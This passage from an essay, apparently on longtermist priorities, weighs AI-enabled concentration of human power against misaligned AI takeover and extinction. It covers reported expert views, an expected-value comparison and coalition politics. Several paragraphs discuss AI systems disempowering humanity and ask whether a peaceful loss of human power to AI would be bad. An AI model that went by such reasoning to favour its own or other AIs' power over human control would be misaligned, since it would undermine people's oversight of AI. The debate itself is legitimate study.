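She found some good reasons for the change. AI models turned out to understand what people want fairly well, which makes it less likely that AI will pursue completely alien goals. AI has improved quickly but not overnight, so ambitious people have time to plan how to control it, while governments may not have time to respond. The US government had also become less respectful of the separation of powers than she would have expected. But she suspected fashion and politics had played a part too. More people find power concentration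 plausible than extinction, so talking about it helps hold a coalition together, which may tempt longtermists to emphasise it.

Hutchinson was still unsure that the two risks were of similar importance. She thought that most attempts to change the distant future stop having an effect, often within years, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. She also thought that human rulers, unlike a misaligned AI, usually have goals that other people are useful for. The dependence argument gives a reason to doubt this, since AI might replace those people.

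In a reply to Hutchinson, the philosopher William MacAskill questioned whether AI safety had ever been mainly about extinction. He thinks that if AI disempowered humanity, our species would probably survive, with perhaps an 80% or higher chance of lasting beyond 2100. Sustaining today's civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AI systems that cared slightly about keeping people alive would be enough. On this view, an AI takeover and a human dictatorship are bad for much the same reason, which is that the wrong party decides the future.

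Others doubt that humans would survive disempowerment. Tristan Katz, who also replied to Hutchinson, thinks there are compelling arguments that it would most likely end in extinction. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans are unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. If he is right, gradual disempowerment belongs on the list of catastrophic AI risks even for people who care only about extinction.

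MacAskill also reported a survey from a February 2026 summit on existential security, in which sixteen people ranked nine areas by where they would send a highly capable person. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. Respondents were also judging where one more person would do the most good, which is different from judging which danger is greatest. MacAskill guessed that AI safety receives 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as AI-enabled power concentration, so a respondent could think misaligned AI was the greater danger and still rank it second.

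A simple calculation shows how much the ranking depends on whether a dictatorship would last. Suppose that a good long-term future is worth 100 units, a permanent world dictatorship 20 and extinction nothing. A dictatorship that falls after a generation costs almost nothing on this scale, because the future is so long. With the same budget, a donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000 or, since fewer people are working on it, lower the chance of a world dictatorship by 5 in 10,000. If q is the chance that the dictatorship would be permanent, the expected gains are:

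Preventing extinction: 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 units

Preventing dictatorship: 0.0005 × q × 80 = 0.04q units

Preventing extinction and preventing dictatorship are equally valuable if q is 25%. If q is 1%, as someone might think if they expect the effects of most political changes to fade, preventing extinction is 25 times as valuable. If q is 50%, preventing dictatorship is twice as valuable. People who agree about how likely a coup is can therefore disagree about which to work on.

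Preventing extinction might not have a lasting effect either. Ben Millwood, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that preventing extinction now only delays it unless the risk later becomes very low and stays there. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises a similar argument by the philosopher David Thorstad. If humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving later dangers, with or without a dictator, both gains fall by half and the break-even point stays at 25%. The argument weakens the case for spending money on the far future rather than on people alive today, but it doesn't favour either risk over the other.

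Dictatorship could change the risk of extinction. For example, a dictator might hand more control to AI to stay in power, which would make an AI takeover easier.

Thirty years of worldwide tyranny also count for almost nothing in this calculation, even though billions of people would live and die under that tyranny. Someone who isn't a longtermist has good reason to reject that weighting, and would then care much less about q.

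### Whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad

The value assigned to a dictatorship, 20 units, matters as much as the chance that it lasts. If a dictatorship were worth 90 units, preventing even a permanent one would gain only 0.005 units, half as much as preventing extinction. So the ranking depends partly on what the people or machines in power would do with the future.

Some people doubt that a peaceful loss of power to AI would be bad. Aristocrats lost much of their power as industry grew, but many still lived comfortably, and most other people eventually gained. People might likewise lose influence to AI systems while growing richer by trading with them. If AI systems can have experiences and interests, their lives would matter too.

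JKM (2026), in *Longtermist EA's Hidden Human Bias*, gives this view some support by arguing that longtermists overemphasise human survival and give humans a special status that conflicts with their own principle of impartiality. The standard definitions of existential risk can be read as covering more than humans. Bostrom's refers to intelligent life from Earth. Ord's refers to humanity, but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of other animals or of humanity's successors.

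Aristocrats owned land that other people needed, whereas people without property would have little to trade once AI did their work better, which makes the comparison less comforting. It is also uncertain whether AI systems have experiences. If they don't, a civilisation made up only of AI systems might be worth nothing to anybody.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to AI systems that flourish in their own right, so it doesn't make a human dictator with obedient machines any more acceptable. Someone could therefore stop counting peaceful disempowerment by AI as a catastrophe and still count power concentration as one. Davidson's ranking in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is similar, but his reason is that he thinks gradual disempowerment with aligned AI is much less likely.

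### Trust, focus and coalitions

People who think power concentration is a catastrophic risk might still decide not to campaign on it. *Preventing AI safety politicization* advises AI safety advocates to stay out of existing disputes, such as those between socialism and capitalism or Silicon Valley and Washington. It describes AI ethics as associated with the left, and says that linking AI safety too closely to that field could make AI safety a partisan issue. It also warns against appearing hostile to AI ethics, and recommends public statements from experts across the political spectrum.

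In *the flood*, the policy writer Anton Leicht describes the drawbacks of a broad coalition. The American alliance against unregulated AI includes people who would have been at the Democratic convention in 2016 and others who would have been at Breitbart, a right-wing news site. It is good at blocking things but agrees on little else. AI safety advocates might accept a federal law that overrode the states' AI laws if it contained strong protections against the worst dangers, but Leicht thinks most of their allies, including child safety groups and trade unions, never would. He wonders how many potential sponsors the coalition strategy has scared away from the Trahan-Obernolte bill, a proposal from one Democrat and one Republican.

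On the other side, Schneier and Sanders argued in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) that AI would become more important in politics as its costs and effects grew. They wanted the debate to cover lost jobs and the influence of monopolistic technology companies. In *Making AI Political* (2025), the computer scientist Julian Togelius argues that politics is unavoidable because even deciding to change no laws is a political decision. He considers concentration of power one of the most obvious issues.

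AI safety advocates may be drawn into politics even if they avoid discussing power. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* observes that people often judge a proposal by its effect on the balance of power, even if the arguments for it are good. Critics have already attacked AI safety for relying on billionaires' money, and have asked whose values AI would follow. If an advocate proposes licences for the most powerful models without mentioning monopoly, owners of small AI companies will raise the issue themselves.

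Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI's political effects in the midterms, which suggests that doing so needn't be partisan yet. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* also describes voters' concerns about AI as mostly non-partisan so far. But people who agree about the danger may disagree about remedies. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, people worried about concentrated power wanted opposite outcomes, because some feared a government that wanted AI without limits and others feared a company that wanted to set limits for the military.

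How much AI safety loses by taking on political risks depends on which measures its advocates support. A bill that taxes AI companies to pay for public jobs will divide legislators along familiar political lines. A rule that no single person may control military AI, or that auditors must check models for secret loyalties, is closer to AI safety researchers' expertise and doesn't require anyone to take a position on capitalism. These narrower measures also address the kind of power concentration that is most likely to be permanent.

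Time and money are limited. An engineer who checks models for secret loyalties can't spend the same hours testing whether they deceive their developers. The opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, is also based on these limits. But Hutchinson notes that some measures serve both causes, including slower AI development and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

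Some measures reduce the risk of extinction but increase the risk of concentrated power, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned about restricting AI to a trusted minority. An adviser who thought only about extinction could recommend putting all advanced AI under a single authority without considering the danger from the officials in charge.
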